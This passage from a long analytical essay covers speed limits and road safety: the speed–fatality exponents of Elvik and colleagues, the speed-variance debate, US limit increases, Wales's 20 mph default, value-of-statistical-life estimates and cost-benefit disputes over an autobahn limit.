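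Rune Elvik, who warned about the cost of Vision Zero, has re-estimated the exponents several times. In 2009 he found that deaths rose with speed to the power of 4.6 on rural roads and motorways but only 3.0 in towns, according to the French road safety observatory, ONISR (2019). In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) asked whether better cars had made speed less important. They looked for studies of changes to speed limits or their enforcement, with data from after 2000. They left out speed humps, which change the road as well as the speed. Their best estimates of the exponent were 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents, so speed seemed to matter more than before.

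With an exponent of 5.5, a 5 percent fall in mean speed cuts deaths by about a quarter (0.95^5.5 = 0.754). One of the Norwegian cases is similar. When the limit on 741 km of road fell from 80 to 70 km/h, mean speed fell by 5.4 percent, from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h, and deaths fell by 29 percent. Chance could just about explain a fall in deaths of that size on those roads alone, so researchers pool many such cases.

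Elvik and colleagues suggest that modern cars may have made the relationship steeper. A driver with stability control and emergency braking might just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas the same driver in an older car might have crashed at both speeds. They admit that few data points support this.

The 5.5 is also less certain than it looks. It rests on 18 estimates, and a simple average that gives large studies their full weight is only 4.4, which would make the fall in deaths 20 percent. The 5.5 also applies only to roads where traffic averaged 95 km/h or less. On faster roads, the few available estimates are 10 or even 16. Taken literally, they would mean that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h prevents almost all deaths, which the researchers find implausible. The evidence is therefore weakest for very fast motorways like the ones Germans argue about.

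### The exponential alternative

In the power model only the percentage change in speed matters. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h prevents the same share of deaths as slowing from 90 to 60. Elvik proposed an exponential model in which the change in km/h matters instead:

*Y*₁ = *Y*₀*e*^(*β*(*V*₁ − *V*₀))

Elvik and colleagues estimate *β* at 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury accidents. With the estimate for deaths, slowing from 30 to 20 km/h would prevent 55 percent of deaths, and slowing from 90 to 60 would prevent 91 percent. For small changes in speed, the exponential model behaves like a power model whose exponent is *β* times the speed, so the exponent for deaths is 4 at 50 km/h and about 7 at 90. That would explain why Elvik had found a lower exponent in towns. Both models fit the data very well, so the choice between them matters mainly at high and low speeds.

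| Model | Fall in deaths if mean speed drops 5 percent |
|---|---|
| Nilsson's formula, in the example above | 20% |
| 2009 exponent for towns (3.0) | 14% |
| 2009 exponent for rural roads and motorways (4.6) | 21% |
| 2019 exponent (5.5) | 25% |
| 2019 exponential model, starting from 50 km/h | 18% |
| 2019 exponential model, starting from 90 km/h | 30% |

A steeper curve makes van Benthem's results easier to believe. The 44 percent rise in fatal accidents he found looked too large for an extra 3.5 mph when the exponent was 4, but an exponent of 5.5 would give a rise of 37 percent. A steeper curve also narrows the gap between the speed that is best for the driver and the speed that is best for society, because drivers have more reason of their own to slow down. A driver who bears half the crash cost goes 11 percent too fast with an exponent of 5.5, compared with 15 percent with an exponent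 of 4.

### Whether differences in speed cause the crashes

According to a rival theory, differences in speed between cars cause crashes. The theory goes back to David Solomon's 1964 study, which American engineers used to support the 85th percentile rule. McCarthy's research review, *Effect of Speed Limits on Speed Distributions and Highway Safety*, describes Solomon's result as a U-shaped curve, because the risk was higher for drivers travelling well below or well above the average speed.

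Differences in speed could plausibly cause crashes by leading drivers to overtake each other. On a motorway with ten cars to the kilometre, a driver going 10 km/h faster than everyone else overtakes 100 cars an hour, and a driver going 10 km/h slower is overtaken by 100. If overtaking is what causes crashes, the two are equally dangerous, and a driver who matches the traffic is safe at any speed.

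In 1985 the economist Charles Lave applied this idea to the 55 mph limit. He reasoned that average speed determines how bad crashes are, while the spread of speeds determines how often they happen. He measured the spread as the gap between the 85th percentile speed and the average, and compared death rates across American states on six types of road in 1981 and 1982, allowing for enforcement and access to hospitals. After he accounted for the spread, average speed had no statistically significant effect in any of the 12 comparisons, and in 10 of them the death rate was slightly lower where traffic was faster.

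If Lave was right, a speed limit works much like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Each driver is safest at the speed everyone else is doing, and it hardly matters whether they all settle on 55 or 65 mph. Drivers can use the posted limit to predict how fast others will go. Someone who rejects paternalism and thinks fast driving harms nobody could still support such a limit, because each driver would want to keep to it once the others did. But a limit that most people ignore would make the roads more dangerous if a law-abiding minority obeyed it, and the police would have as much reason to stop slow drivers as fast ones.

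Lave's results were weaker than his conclusion. In half of his 12 comparisons, those for urban interstates, urban freeways and minor rural roads, neither average speed nor the spread of speeds had a significant effect on the death rate. All the states also had the same 55 mph limit in those years, which left him less variation in average speed to study.

Three comments on Lave's paper appeared in 1989. Levy and Asch used more information about drivers, such as age, income and drinking, and found that average speed and spread were both dangerous and that each made the other more dangerous. Fowles and Loeb also found that both mattered. Snyder measured the spread separately for the faster and slower halves of the traffic. Deaths rose with the spread in the faster half but not with the spread in the slower half, which is hard to reconcile with a U-shaped curve. Lave replied that his critics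 had mixed different types of road together, and that he largely recovered his original result when he separated them.

### Errors that can produce a U-shaped curve

Solomon could measure the speed of passing traffic, but he had to take the speeds of crashed cars from accident reports, where they are often guesses. Errors in these guesses can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves, because they put some crashed cars at speeds few people drive. For example, if speed makes no difference to risk, traffic averages 60 mph with a standard deviation of 6, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 6, the crash rate at 48 or 72 mph will appear to be 2.7 times the rate at 60.

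Cause and effect can also run the other way. A car may be moving slowly because its driver is about to turn, or because she has seen trouble ahead and braked. If it then crashes, it is counted as a slow car in a crash, even though driving slowly did not cause the crash.

Lave's comparison of whole states has a different problem. A wide spread of speeds would lead to more accidents even if Lave's theory were false, because it means that some people are driving very fast. Suppose a driver's risk depends only on her own speed and follows the exponential model for injury accidents. Her risk is 82 percent higher at 100 km/h than at 90, but only 45 percent lower at 80. If half the drivers do 80 and half do 100, there are 19 percent more injury accidents than if they all do 90, even though no accident in this example is caused by differences in speed between drivers. The extra accidents come from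 the faster drivers, which would also explain why Snyder found an effect only among them.

Three Australian studies avoid some of these problems by comparing crashed cars with other cars at the same place. Elvik and colleagues re-analysed them and found that a driver's risk rose with her own speed nearly as steeply as accidents rise with the average speed of traffic. The traffic researcher Ezra Hauer has objected that the studies did not account for differences between drivers. People who speed may also be reckless in other ways, which would make speed look more dangerous than it is.

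When the US raised the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph, drivers sped up and the spread of their speeds widened. Average speed rose from 60.6 to 64 mph between late 1986 and late 1990, and the spread grew by 0.7 mph, according to federal figures in McCarthy's review. Lave would have expected a more realistic limit to narrow the spread.

One American case does fit his theory. After the authorities cut the limit from 83 to 67 km/h on a 4.8 km stretch, traffic slowed from 93 to 87 km/h, but injury accidents rose by 45 percent. On a longer stretch with a smaller cut, from 80 to 72 km/h, traffic slowed by about 10 km/h and injury accidents fell by 39 percent. A limit far below the speed people want to drive may split traffic into drivers who obey it and drivers who don't.

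Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, concluded that a wider spread of speeds goes with more accidents but that nobody could yet describe the relationship mathematically. The evidence on speed itself is much stronger, since deaths usually fall when traffic slows down on the same road. Getting drivers to travel at similar speeds is at most an additional reason to have a limit, and a reason not to set it so low that most drivers ignore it.

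### Higher limits in the United States

Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, reviews three early studies of the 1987 speed limit increase to 65 mph. They found that deaths or fatal crashes on rural interstates rose by 15, 19 and 22 percent. Another study found that the rise disappeared after about a year, once drivers had got used to the new limit.

Lave and Patrick Elias argued in 1994 that all such studies were wrong to count deaths only on the roads where the limit had changed. States had to prove that drivers obeyed the 55 mph limit, so they sent their patrols to the interstates, where most of the fast traffic was. By 1983 the rural interstates took up 29 percent of patrol hours but had only 9 percent of the deaths. A higher limit would free the police to look for drunk drivers or to patrol more dangerous roads. It would also draw fast drivers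 from side roads to the interstates, the safest roads in the country.

Lave reported in Access Magazine that traffic did move in this way. In states that adopted 65 mph, it grew 1.73 times as fast on rural interstates as on all roads together. The most sophisticated existing model of the 1987 change had shown 15 percent more deaths on rural interstates. When Lave and Elias applied that model to the death rate on all the roads in a state, they found that the statewide rate fell by 3.4 percent.

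Both results could be true. If rural interstates account for 9 percent of a state's road deaths, a 15 percent rise there adds only 1.4 percent to the state's total. For the total to fall by 3.4 percent, deaths on all other roads must have fallen by about 5 percent, which is a large effect for redeployed patrols and diverted traffic to have produced. Two researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, objected that rural interstates have too few deaths for a statewide total to show what happened on them. This explains how Lave and Elias could have missed an increase on those roads, but it doesn't explain the statewide decrease they found.

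The timing also raises doubts. In Lave's simplest comparison, the death rate in states that raised the limit fell by 4.7 percent in 1987 and 1.6 percent in 1988. In states that kept 55 mph, it hardly changed in 1987 and fell by 2.6 percent in 1988. The states that raised the limit therefore did better in 1987, when the higher limit was in force for only part of the year, but slightly worse in 1988, its first full year.

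Farmer, who works for the Insurance Institute, studied the longer period from 1993 to 2017, when 41 states raised their maximum limit to at least 70 mph. He modelled each state's yearly deaths per mile driven, allowing for a national trend, unemployment, the share of young people and seat belt use. For every 5 mph added to a state's maximum limit, the death rate was 8.5 percent higher on interstates and other freeways (with a margin of error from 5.5 to 11.5) and 2.8 percent higher on other roads (0.9 to 4.7). He estimated that the higher limits caused 36,760 deaths over the 25 years, including 1,934 in 2017.

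His estimate for interstates and freeways is plausible, and perhaps low. If drivers go 1.5 to 2 mph faster when the limit rises by 5 mph, an exponent of 5.5 implies about 15 percent more deaths at 65 mph. But a state's maximum limit often applies to only some of its freeways, which would dilute the effect.

The total of 36,760 is less certain, because 63 percent of it comes from the other roads, where the estimated effect is small. A state's maximum limit is usually the limit on its best motorways, so it is a poor direct measure of the limit on a country road. Farmer's formula also doesn't give each state its own baseline, so part of his result may come from comparing places like Wyoming and New Jersey, which differ in much more than their speed limits.

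Even so, Farmer's results are evidence against applying Lave and Elias's finding to later increases. If higher limits on the best roads made the rest of the network safer, deaths on other roads should have fallen as the limits rose, but Farmer found that they increased. The federal rule that had tied patrols to the interstates also ended in 1995. A state could benefit from the end of that rule only once, so even if Lave and Elias were right about 1987, their result doesn't support raising a limit from 70 to 80.

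### The Welsh 20 mph default

On 17 September 2023 Wales lowered the default limit from 30 to 20 mph on restricted roads, mostly residential or busy streets with street lights. The length of road with a 20 mph limit grew from 870 km to about 13,000 km. Wales changed nearly all of its 30 mph streets, so selecting streets with the worst recent records cannot explain the results. Statisticians combine the collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads to follow the same streets over time.

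The Welsh Government counted 1,469 injury collisions on these roads in 2025, 22 percent fewer than the 1,886 in 2022. The latest figures, reported in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026), show larger falls. From April to June 2026 there were 299 collisions, 37 percent fewer than the 477 in the same months of 2023, and casualties fell 35 percent, from 584 to 378.

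The 20 mph limit probably did not cause all of that. Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall* reports that collisions have fallen since the spring of 2025 by 22 percent on 20 and 30 mph roads and by 19 percent on all roads. Since the slower roads have about half of all collisions, collisions on faster roads must have fallen by around 16 percent in a year, without a new limit. Some of the recorded fall may not be real. Peters (2026), in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record*, reports that statisticians have questioned South Wales Police's injury records.

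A comparison with the rest of Britain gives a better estimate. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), from the Welsh parliament's research service, used averages over four quarters to compare the second quarter of 2023 with the end of 2024:

| Change in injury collisions | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% |
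| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% |

If Welsh streets had followed the English trend, collisions would have fallen by 4.7 percent. The remaining fall is about 19 percent, or 24 percent if the comparison is with Scotland. The figure for other Welsh roads barely changed, so a general improvement in Welsh driving or a drop in traffic is unlikely to explain the difference. Collisions on the 20 and 30 mph roads rose by 2 percent in 2025, so the main effect seems to have come in the first year or so.

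Reform, a party that wants to scrap the 20 mph default, pointed to a different number, the 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in 2025, according to Peters (2026), in *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*. That figure covers every road in Wales, and more fatal or serious-injury collisions happened on 60 mph roads than on roads with any other limit.

The number of serious injuries also depends on how the police record them. Dyfed-Powys Police switched in May 2023 from officers' judgement to a fixed list of injuries, which classes more injuries as serious, and South Wales Police followed in November 2025. Senedd Research, using figures adjusted for such changes, found that deaths and serious injuries fell by 17 percent on 20 and 30 mph roads up to the end of 2024 and rose by 7 percent on faster roads. Adjusted figures for all Welsh roads then rose by 9 percent in 2025, compared with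 4 percent for Great Britain. Wales therefore has a problem with serious injuries, but the 20 mph streets do not seem to be causing it. There are too few deaths to help identify the cause, with 96 on all roads in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025.

After Wales introduced 20 mph limits, casualties fell most among people in vehicles. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026) reports about 400 fewer drivers and passengers killed or injured on the affected roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. The lower limit benefited many of the people whose speed it restricted, although campaigners usually defend 20 mph limits as protection for pedestrians and cyclists.

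The government has promised a first evaluation in 2026 and a final one in 2029. Transport for Wales, which monitors the policy, considers three years of collision data the minimum for a sound assessment.

### Choosing what to compare

Authorities rarely change speed limits at random, and their reasons can distort estimates of what the change did. In the late 1980s a researcher named Parker compared 100 stretches of ordinary American road where the limit had changed with 83 similar stretches where it had not. The changes ranged from a 20 mph cut to a 15 mph increase. Average speeds generally changed by less than 2 mph, and Parker found little effect on crashes.

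Parker had wanted to choose the roads at random, but the states refused, so the study covered roads whose limits the states already planned to change. Before the changes, about 80 percent of drivers were breaking the typical limit, and afterwards 57 percent were. Many of the new limits may have legalized the speeds people were already driving. Parker's result is compatible with the power model, which relates deaths to the speed of traffic, not the posted limit. If traffic averaging 40 mph slows by 1 mph, an exponent of 5.5 predicts 13 percent fewer deaths, but the study's 172 miles of road would have too few deaths to detect a drop of that size.

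New Zealand's recent speed limit changes can be used to test for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad spell to be followed by a more normal one whatever anyone does. From 2020 the country lowered limits on many roads, often ones that officials considered especially dangerous. A new government then reversed many of the cuts, raising limits in the first half of 2025. The earlier improvement in safety should disappear as speeds rise if slower traffic caused it, but much of it should remain if the roads had merely recovered from a few bad years.

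In March 2020 the Netherlands cut its daytime motorway limit to 100 km/h to reduce nitrogen pollution, and it restored 130 km/h on a few stretches in 2025. The pandemic reduced traffic in the same month as the cut, so a simple comparison of 2019 with 2020 would attribute the effects of the lockdown to the new limit. The pandemic also changed when people travelled, which complicates comparisons between daytime and night-time, when the older limits still applied.

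Changing the limit on one road can also change driving on nearby roads used for comparison. Between 1986 and 1988 the share of drivers exceeding 65 mph on rural interstates rose by 48 percent in states that adopted the new limit and by 18 percent in states that kept 55. If the new limit encouraged people to speed elsewhere, a study that uses those states for comparison will underestimate the harm. Traffic that moves onto the faster road brings some of its crashes along, which makes a study overestimate the harm. Farmer and van Benthem allowed for the extra traffic by measuring accidents per mile driven, but they could not allow for a change in who was driving.

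Enforcement is harder to allow for, because few studies measure it. A state that raises its limit but polices it strictly may see little change in speed, and a researcher who looks only at the posted limit will conclude that limits don't matter. Elvik and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring every study to report how fast people drove. They also warn that police officers, unlike cameras, catch drunk and unbelted drivers while enforcing a limit, so some of the lives saved may have little to do with speed.

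## What a life is worth against an hour saved

Even if researchers agreed on how many people a higher speed limit kills, a government would still have to decide how many hours of saved travel time could justify those deaths. Supporters of Vision Zero refuse to trade lives for time. Economists weigh the two by putting a monetary value on each, and many of their disputes over particular limits are about those values or about which other costs and benefits to include.

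### Where the official prices come from

Researchers usually derive the VSL from wages. They compare what workers earn with how often people die in their jobs, allowing for differences between the workers, the jobs and the regions. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, sets out the standard calculation, which multiplies the extra hourly pay for a riskier job by the 2,000 hours a full-time employee works in a year. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills four more workers per 100,000 each year and pays 20 cents more an hour. Then

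VSL = (2,000 × $0.20) / (4/100,000) = $10 million

The method assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are. It also assumes that the researcher has allowed for everything else that affects pay, which is difficult. People who can earn more can afford to choose safer work, so danger may appear to lower wages in a careless comparison.

Purchases are a second source of estimates. If a buyer pays $300 for an optional air bag that cuts her risk of dying by 1 in 20,000, she values her life at $6 million or more. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015) uses air bag regulations to make this kind of estimate. Researchers can also ask people what they would pay for a safer road or cleaner air. A survey can cover any risk, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they name, and few people have a firm idea of what 1 in 20,000 means.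 Governments seldom commission a new study for each decision. They commonly borrow from existing ones, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, so errors in the published estimates carry over into policy.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Officials adjust it each year for prices and real incomes. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* values travel time at a percentage of hourly income, and the percentage depends on the kind of trip. Caltrans (2026) lists the federal values, in 2024 dollars, as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel, $28.20 for personal travel between cities and $37.20 for business travel.

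The department shows how to use these numbers in *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants. In its invented example, trains at a level crossing delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and seven people have died there in ten years. With 1.52 people in the average car, the delays cost $403,155 a year. The deaths cost $9.59 million a year at the 2024 VSL of $13.7 million, so nearly all the benefit of a bridge would come from saving lives. At these values, one life is worth about 630,000 hours of local travel, or 72 years of driving day and night.

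The example values two minutes at one thirtieth of the value of an hour. Some analysts object that people can do little with a couple of spare minutes, so a million small savings are worth less than the same total time in long blocks. If they are right, official methods overvalue faster traffic, because most drivers gain only a few minutes from it.

### What the states accepted in 1987

In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) inferred how much states valued a life from their decision to raise the limit on rural interstates to 65 mph. After the change, speeds on these roads rose by about 4 percent, or 2.5 mph, and the fatality rate rose by roughly 35 percent.

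Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), gives the totals needed to follow the division. From 1982 to 1986, vehicles spent 6.122 billion hours on the rural interstates of the states that later raised the limit, and 5,187 people died there. Driving 4 percent faster would have saved about 235 million of those hours, and a 35 percent rise would have meant about 1,815 more deaths. That is roughly 130,000 hours per death. The economists' own estimate, from a statistical model, is about 125,000 hours, which they valued at the average wage:

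125,000 hours × $12.33 ≈ $1.54 million

The figure is in 1997 dollars, equal to about $3 million today, and has a sampling error of about a third. The higher speed saved less than four minutes on a 100-mile trip, and one more person died for roughly every two million of these trips.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone found almost no relationship when they simply compared speeds and deaths, probably because people slow down when snow or roadworks make a road dangerous. They therefore looked only at the changes in speed that came from the new limit. They used data for 1982 to 1993 from 21 states that raised the limit and seven that did not. They compared rural interstates with urban interstates and rural main roads, where the limit had to stay the same.

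This approach assumes that the new limit affected deaths only by changing speeds, but Lave and Elias thought it also moved police patrols and fast drivers from one road to another. If fast drivers left the comparison roads for the interstates, some of the 35 percent rise came from deaths that would otherwise have happened on the comparison roads, and the states gained more than 125,000 hours for each additional death.

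The $1.54 million is an upper bound on what these states would have paid to prevent a death. When someone sells a bicycle for $150, we learn that it was worth at most $150 to him, and perhaps much less. Similarly, a state that accepted one more death in exchange for $1.54 million of travel time cannot have valued preventing that death at more than that. The bound applies only to the average of the states that raised the limit, since those that refused may have valued life more highly or expected to save less time.

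This reading of the decision assumes that legislators knew the likely effects and wanted what a typical driver wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone point out that the National Academy's 1984 study had circulated widely and that no state later reversed its decision. But a legislator could have read that study and still expected fewer deaths than followed. If she expected a 15 percent rise, the lowest of the early estimates, the hours saved per death would have been about 300,000, worth $3.7 million. Her vote would then be consistent with any VSL up to that amount.

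The 125,000 hours are hours of vehicle travel. At an average of 1.52 people per vehicle, the saving is 190,000 hours of people's time. However, the Department of Transportation values time on personal trips between cities at only 70 percent of hourly income. At that rate, the value per death is about $1.6 million, close to the original figure.

At today's official VSL of $14.2 million, the 1987 speed limit increase fails a cost-benefit test. Dividing the VSL by the 125,000 vehicle-hours saved per additional death gives a break-even value of $113.60 per vehicle-hour, or about $75 an hour per person. That is more than two and a half times the official value of $28.20 for travel between cities. Van Benthem, using a different method, also found that the higher limit's benefits exceeded its costs only if a life was worth much less than governments assume. But the 125,000 figure is based on the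 roads and cars of the 1980s. If rural interstates were half as deadly now, a 35 percent rise in deaths would mean half as many additional deaths, and the break-even value would fall to about $37 an hour per person, still above the official value.

### Whether published values are too high

Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspected that published VSLs were inflated, and used their own data to show how this could happen. They estimated the value of the time saved per death separately for each of the 21 states, as if 21 researchers had each studied one. The estimates ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas, which is impossible, to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Differences this large could easily be due to chance, so the true value may be the same in every state. The weighted average of the estimates was $1.14 million.

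Only Colorado, Iowa and South Dakota gave statistically significant results. If journals had published only those three studies, readers would have seen an average of $2.31 million, twice the average for all the states. When data are noisy, an estimate usually has to be large to be statistically significant, so a journal that requires significance tends to publish large estimates.

Their data from 21 states show that selective reporting could inflate the VSL, but the official values rest mainly on wage studies. In 2012 Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles took the best estimate from each of 39 wage studies and concluded that correcting for this bias would cut the average VSL by 70 to 80 percent, to about $1.1 million. Such corrections rely on the fact that imprecise studies should miss the true value in both directions. If most of them report high values, some low results are probably missing.

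Viscusi first replied in *The Role of Publication Selection Bias* (2014), where he found that the bias was no longer statistically significant in studies using a newer census of deaths at work, which measures the danger of each job better. In a second reply in 2018, he argued that choosing one best estimate from each study creates a further bias, since an author may prefer the number that agrees with earlier work, perhaps including a reviewer's. He therefore collected all 1,025 estimates from 68 studies. In 2015 dollars, correcting for publication selection bias lowered their average from $12.0 million to $8.1 million. When he used only the best estimate from each study, the correction lowered the average from $12.2 million to $3.5 million.

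Viscusi concludes that government agencies are right to rely on this literature. The Department of Transportation's value for 2015 was $9.6 million, fairly close to his $8.1 million. But his correction still lowers the average by a third, and the 1,025 estimates are far from independent, because a typical study reports many versions of one analysis. A flaw in the study's data or method affects all of them.

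Whether the 1987 increase was justified could depend on which of his two corrected values is used. With a VSL of $8.1 million, the time saved would have to be worth about $43 per person per hour to justify the increase. With $3.5 million, about $18 would be enough, which is between the federal values for local and intercity travel when all are in 2015 dollars.

### What to count on the autobahn

Omitting a cost can matter as much as mispricing one. In 1983 Kamerud calculated that the American 55 mph limit made little difference to the total cost of travel, but he valued a death at only around $12,000, which included nothing for the loss of life itself. Elvik notes in *How can the notion of optimal speed limits best be applied* (2018) that even a value of $200,000 per death would have made the limit's benefits exceed its costs.

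The German dispute is more sophisticated but has the same difficulty. Thiedig's *An economic cost-benefit analysis of a general speed limit on German highways* (2018), based on his master's thesis at the Free University of Berlin, compared the German and Dutch sections of two motorways that cross the border. The Netherlands then had a general limit of 130 km/h. Thiedig used speeds recorded from 2015 to 2017 and accidents from 2005 to 2016, and put a price on travel time, casualties, fuel and emissions. He found that a German limit of 130 km/h for cars would benefit society on both motorways, though by different amounts.

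Thiedig had little earlier German work to build on. A 2007 study of the state of Brandenburg had estimated a net benefit of €5.3 million a year from the same limit, counting only accidents and travel time. Thiedig's comparison is broader but cannot separate the limit's effect from other differences across the border, such as policing, driving habits and how each country classifies accidents. It also uses a small sample of two motorways in one German state.

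In 2023, Gössling and colleagues estimated a net national gain of €951 million a year. Their estimate covers the whole network but depends on more assumptions. *German motorways*, a critique from the free-market research institute IREF, shares Sieg's objection to counting savings on fuel tax and raises several others.

IREF's strongest point is about the infrastructure savings. The analysis converted the 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that a limit would save each year into 8.55 billion kilometres of driving, then counted €576 million in savings on the roads and supply chains that this traffic would have needed. But slower cars emit less mainly because they burn less fuel per kilometre, so most of those kilometres would still be driven. Some of the €576 million may be a real saving in fuel production, so removing all of it probably goes too far.

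The objection is weaker on carbon. Gössling and colleagues valued each tonne at €195, the estimated damage it does, whereas IREF would use about €50, the cost of avoiding a tonne by cheaper means. The lower figure is right if Germany would otherwise make the same cut elsewhere for €50 a tonne. If nobody would make that cut, the limit prevents an estimated €195 of damage for each tonne it avoids.

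The corrections can be applied one after another:

| What the estimate counts | Net gain from a 130 km/h limit (€ million a year) |
|---|---|
| Everything in the published estimate | 951 |
| Without savings on fuel tax | 573 |
| Also without roads and supply chains | −3 |
| Also with carbon at €50 a tonne | about −220 |

IREF also doubts the value placed on time. In the published estimate, the benefits drivers get from having no limit exceed their fuel and crash costs by only €32 million a year. IREF argues that if maintenance, insurance and depreciation were included, drivers would lose by going fast, which "does not make much sense". However, *Road speed limit matters* (Alcaraz Carrillo de Albornoz, Molina Millán and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which maintenance depends mostly on how rough the road is and depreciation mostly on the car's age, so speed adds little to either.

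Thiedig calculated that drivers on both motorways would themselves gain from a limit, a result that IREF considers absurd. He suggests that they misjudge how time saved compares with fuel burnt. But drivers who value their time above the official figure would choose the same speeds, so his data cannot show which drivers are making a mistake.

IREF concludes that a limit would probably cost society more than it gained. That conclusion requires accepting nearly all of the corrections in full and assuming that the estimate has no errors in the other direction. IREF itself reports that casualties fell by 57 percent on a 62 km stretch of autobahn between Berlin and Hamburg after the authorities introduced a 130 km/h limit in December 2002. If officials chose that stretch for its bad record, the fall overstates the effect of the limit, but even half that effect would be worth a good deal at any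 official VSL.

Governments often consider only one effect of a speed limit. Alcaraz Carrillo de Albornoz and colleagues propose adding up the costs of time, vehicle operation, crashes, greenhouse gases and air pollution, and choosing the limit with the lowest total. They suspect that authorities do not always carry out a technical analysis before changing a limit. They apply their method to two Spanish decisions. In 2011 the national government cut the motorway limit from 120 to 110 km/h to save fuel and reduce the trade deficit. In 2017 Madrid lowered the limit on its M-30 ring road from 90 to 70 km/h on days of high pollution.

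If everyone drove at the limit, the motorway cut would add less than 3 seconds per kilometre and the Madrid cut more than 11. For a driver whose time is worth €20 an hour, the delay costs 1.5 cents per kilometre on the motorway and 6.3 cents in Madrid, so the Madrid limit needs about four times as much benefit per kilometre to justify it. In the rush hour, though, traffic may already be moving at less than 70 km/h, in which case the lower limit adds no delay.

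### Time gained by breaking the law

Much of the time that faster driving saves goes to people who are breaking the limit. Some would leave that time out of the calculation, just as a burglar's gains are not counted as a benefit of burglary. This choice greatly affects decisions about enforcement. Suppose cameras slow traffic from 88 km/h to the legal 80. Each driver loses about 4 seconds per kilometre, worth 2.3 cents at €20 an hour. If that loss doesn't count, any camera that prevents more harm than it costs to run is worth installing.

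The burglary comparison fails as a guide to what the limit should be. The speeds in Ashenfelter and Greenstone's study imply that traffic averaged a little over 62 mph before 1987, when the limit was 55, and about 65 afterwards, so the real saving was around 2 seconds a mile. If time gained illegally did not count, an analyst would have to treat the earlier drivers as if they had been doing 55, and the saving would appear to be 10 seconds a mile. A government could then claim large benefits by legalizing the speeds people already drove, even if nobody arrived any sooner.

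Leaving out the time drivers save by speeding is also circular, because the existing limit would decide whose time counts in judging that limit. A government should therefore count that time when it chooses the limit. There is a better case for ignoring it when deciding how strictly to enforce the limit, since the calculation behind the limit has already included it. Even then, a police force that gives no weight to drivers' time may spend more on slowing them down than the safety gain is worth.

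### The best limit from four points of view

In 2002, Elvik estimated the best speed limits for Norway and Sweden from four points of view, stating which effects each one covered. The first was that of society as a whole, which included every effect, and the other three were narrower. A road user ignores most of the noise and pollution that fall on others. A taxpayer leaves out costs that motoring taxes have already covered, much as Tscharaktschiew later did for Germany. A resident judges traffic by its effects on people living along the road.

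The best speed limits were generally highest from the road user's and taxpayer's points of view and lowest from the resident's. When everything was counted, Norway's limits were about right, except on rural highways, where 70 km/h was better than 80. Sweden's were too high on rural highways and too low in towns.

More recent estimates favour higher speeds. Elvik's 2018 review reports that the best limit for Norway was never below 60 km/h, even on streets where the limit was 30. Norwegian roads had become much safer, and the cost of injuries per kilometre driven had fallen by at least half on every class of road since the 1990s. The official value of car travel time had also risen faster than the value of preventing injuries. Raising traffic from 30 to 60 km/h would increase injury costs from 0.47 to 2.25 kroner per kilometre, but it would save each vehicle a minute over that distance. In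 a poorer country, the best speed can be below the limit. A study of an Iranian motorway with a limit of 110 km/h found that the best speed was 73, partly because low incomes meant a low value of time.

Elvik thinks a flawed method produced the Norwegian result, which taken literally means that too few people are being hurt on the country's streets. The method counts only motor traffic. In a simple example, he assumes that lowering an urban limit from 50 to 30 km/h would slow traffic from 49.5 to 41.3 km/h and reduce driving by 12.8 percent. Some people would walk or cycle instead, and those who already did would have a more pleasant trip. When he includes these effects, the best limit tends to be lower. He also argues that analysts should help governments reach their goals, not tell them that the goals are misguided. That view could tempt an analyst to keep adding items until the result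 suits the government. But leaving out pedestrians was a mistake regardless of the government's goals, because they use the street too.

Elvik found that the total cost of travel on motorways hardly changed between 70 and 110 km/h, so the choice of limit within that range was almost arbitrary. The formula for the social optimum helps explain why. In the earlier example, with time worth €20 an hour and a best speed of 100 km/h, each kilometre at 90 km/h costs 22.2 cents in time and 3.3 cents in crashes. At 110 km/h it costs 18.2 cents in time and 7.3 cents in crashes, so the total is 25.5 cents at both speeds. Fuel costs make the total vary even less, because they are lowest at around 70 km/h and so offset part of the time lost at low speeds. A government that looks only at the total has no reason to prefer 90 to 110, although crashes cost more than twice as much at 110.

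## Whether drivers cancel out safety rules by taking more risk

Estimates of how many lives a safety rule will save can be too high if drivers respond by taking more risk. Economists call this response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1975 that American car safety standards had not reduced road deaths. Keeler's *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by W. E. Weber and Lester Lave (not Charles Lave, who studied the 55 mph limit).

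### How a safer car can lead to worse driving

Peltzman described drivers as trading safety for "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and whatever else they can get only by accepting more danger. A driver without a seat belt holds back partly because a crash might kill her. A belt reduces the average harm a crash does to her, so she has less reason to hold back and may drive faster or less carefully. If she does, she crashes more often. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, who now face faster cars, so some of the harm moves from the people in the car to the people outside it.

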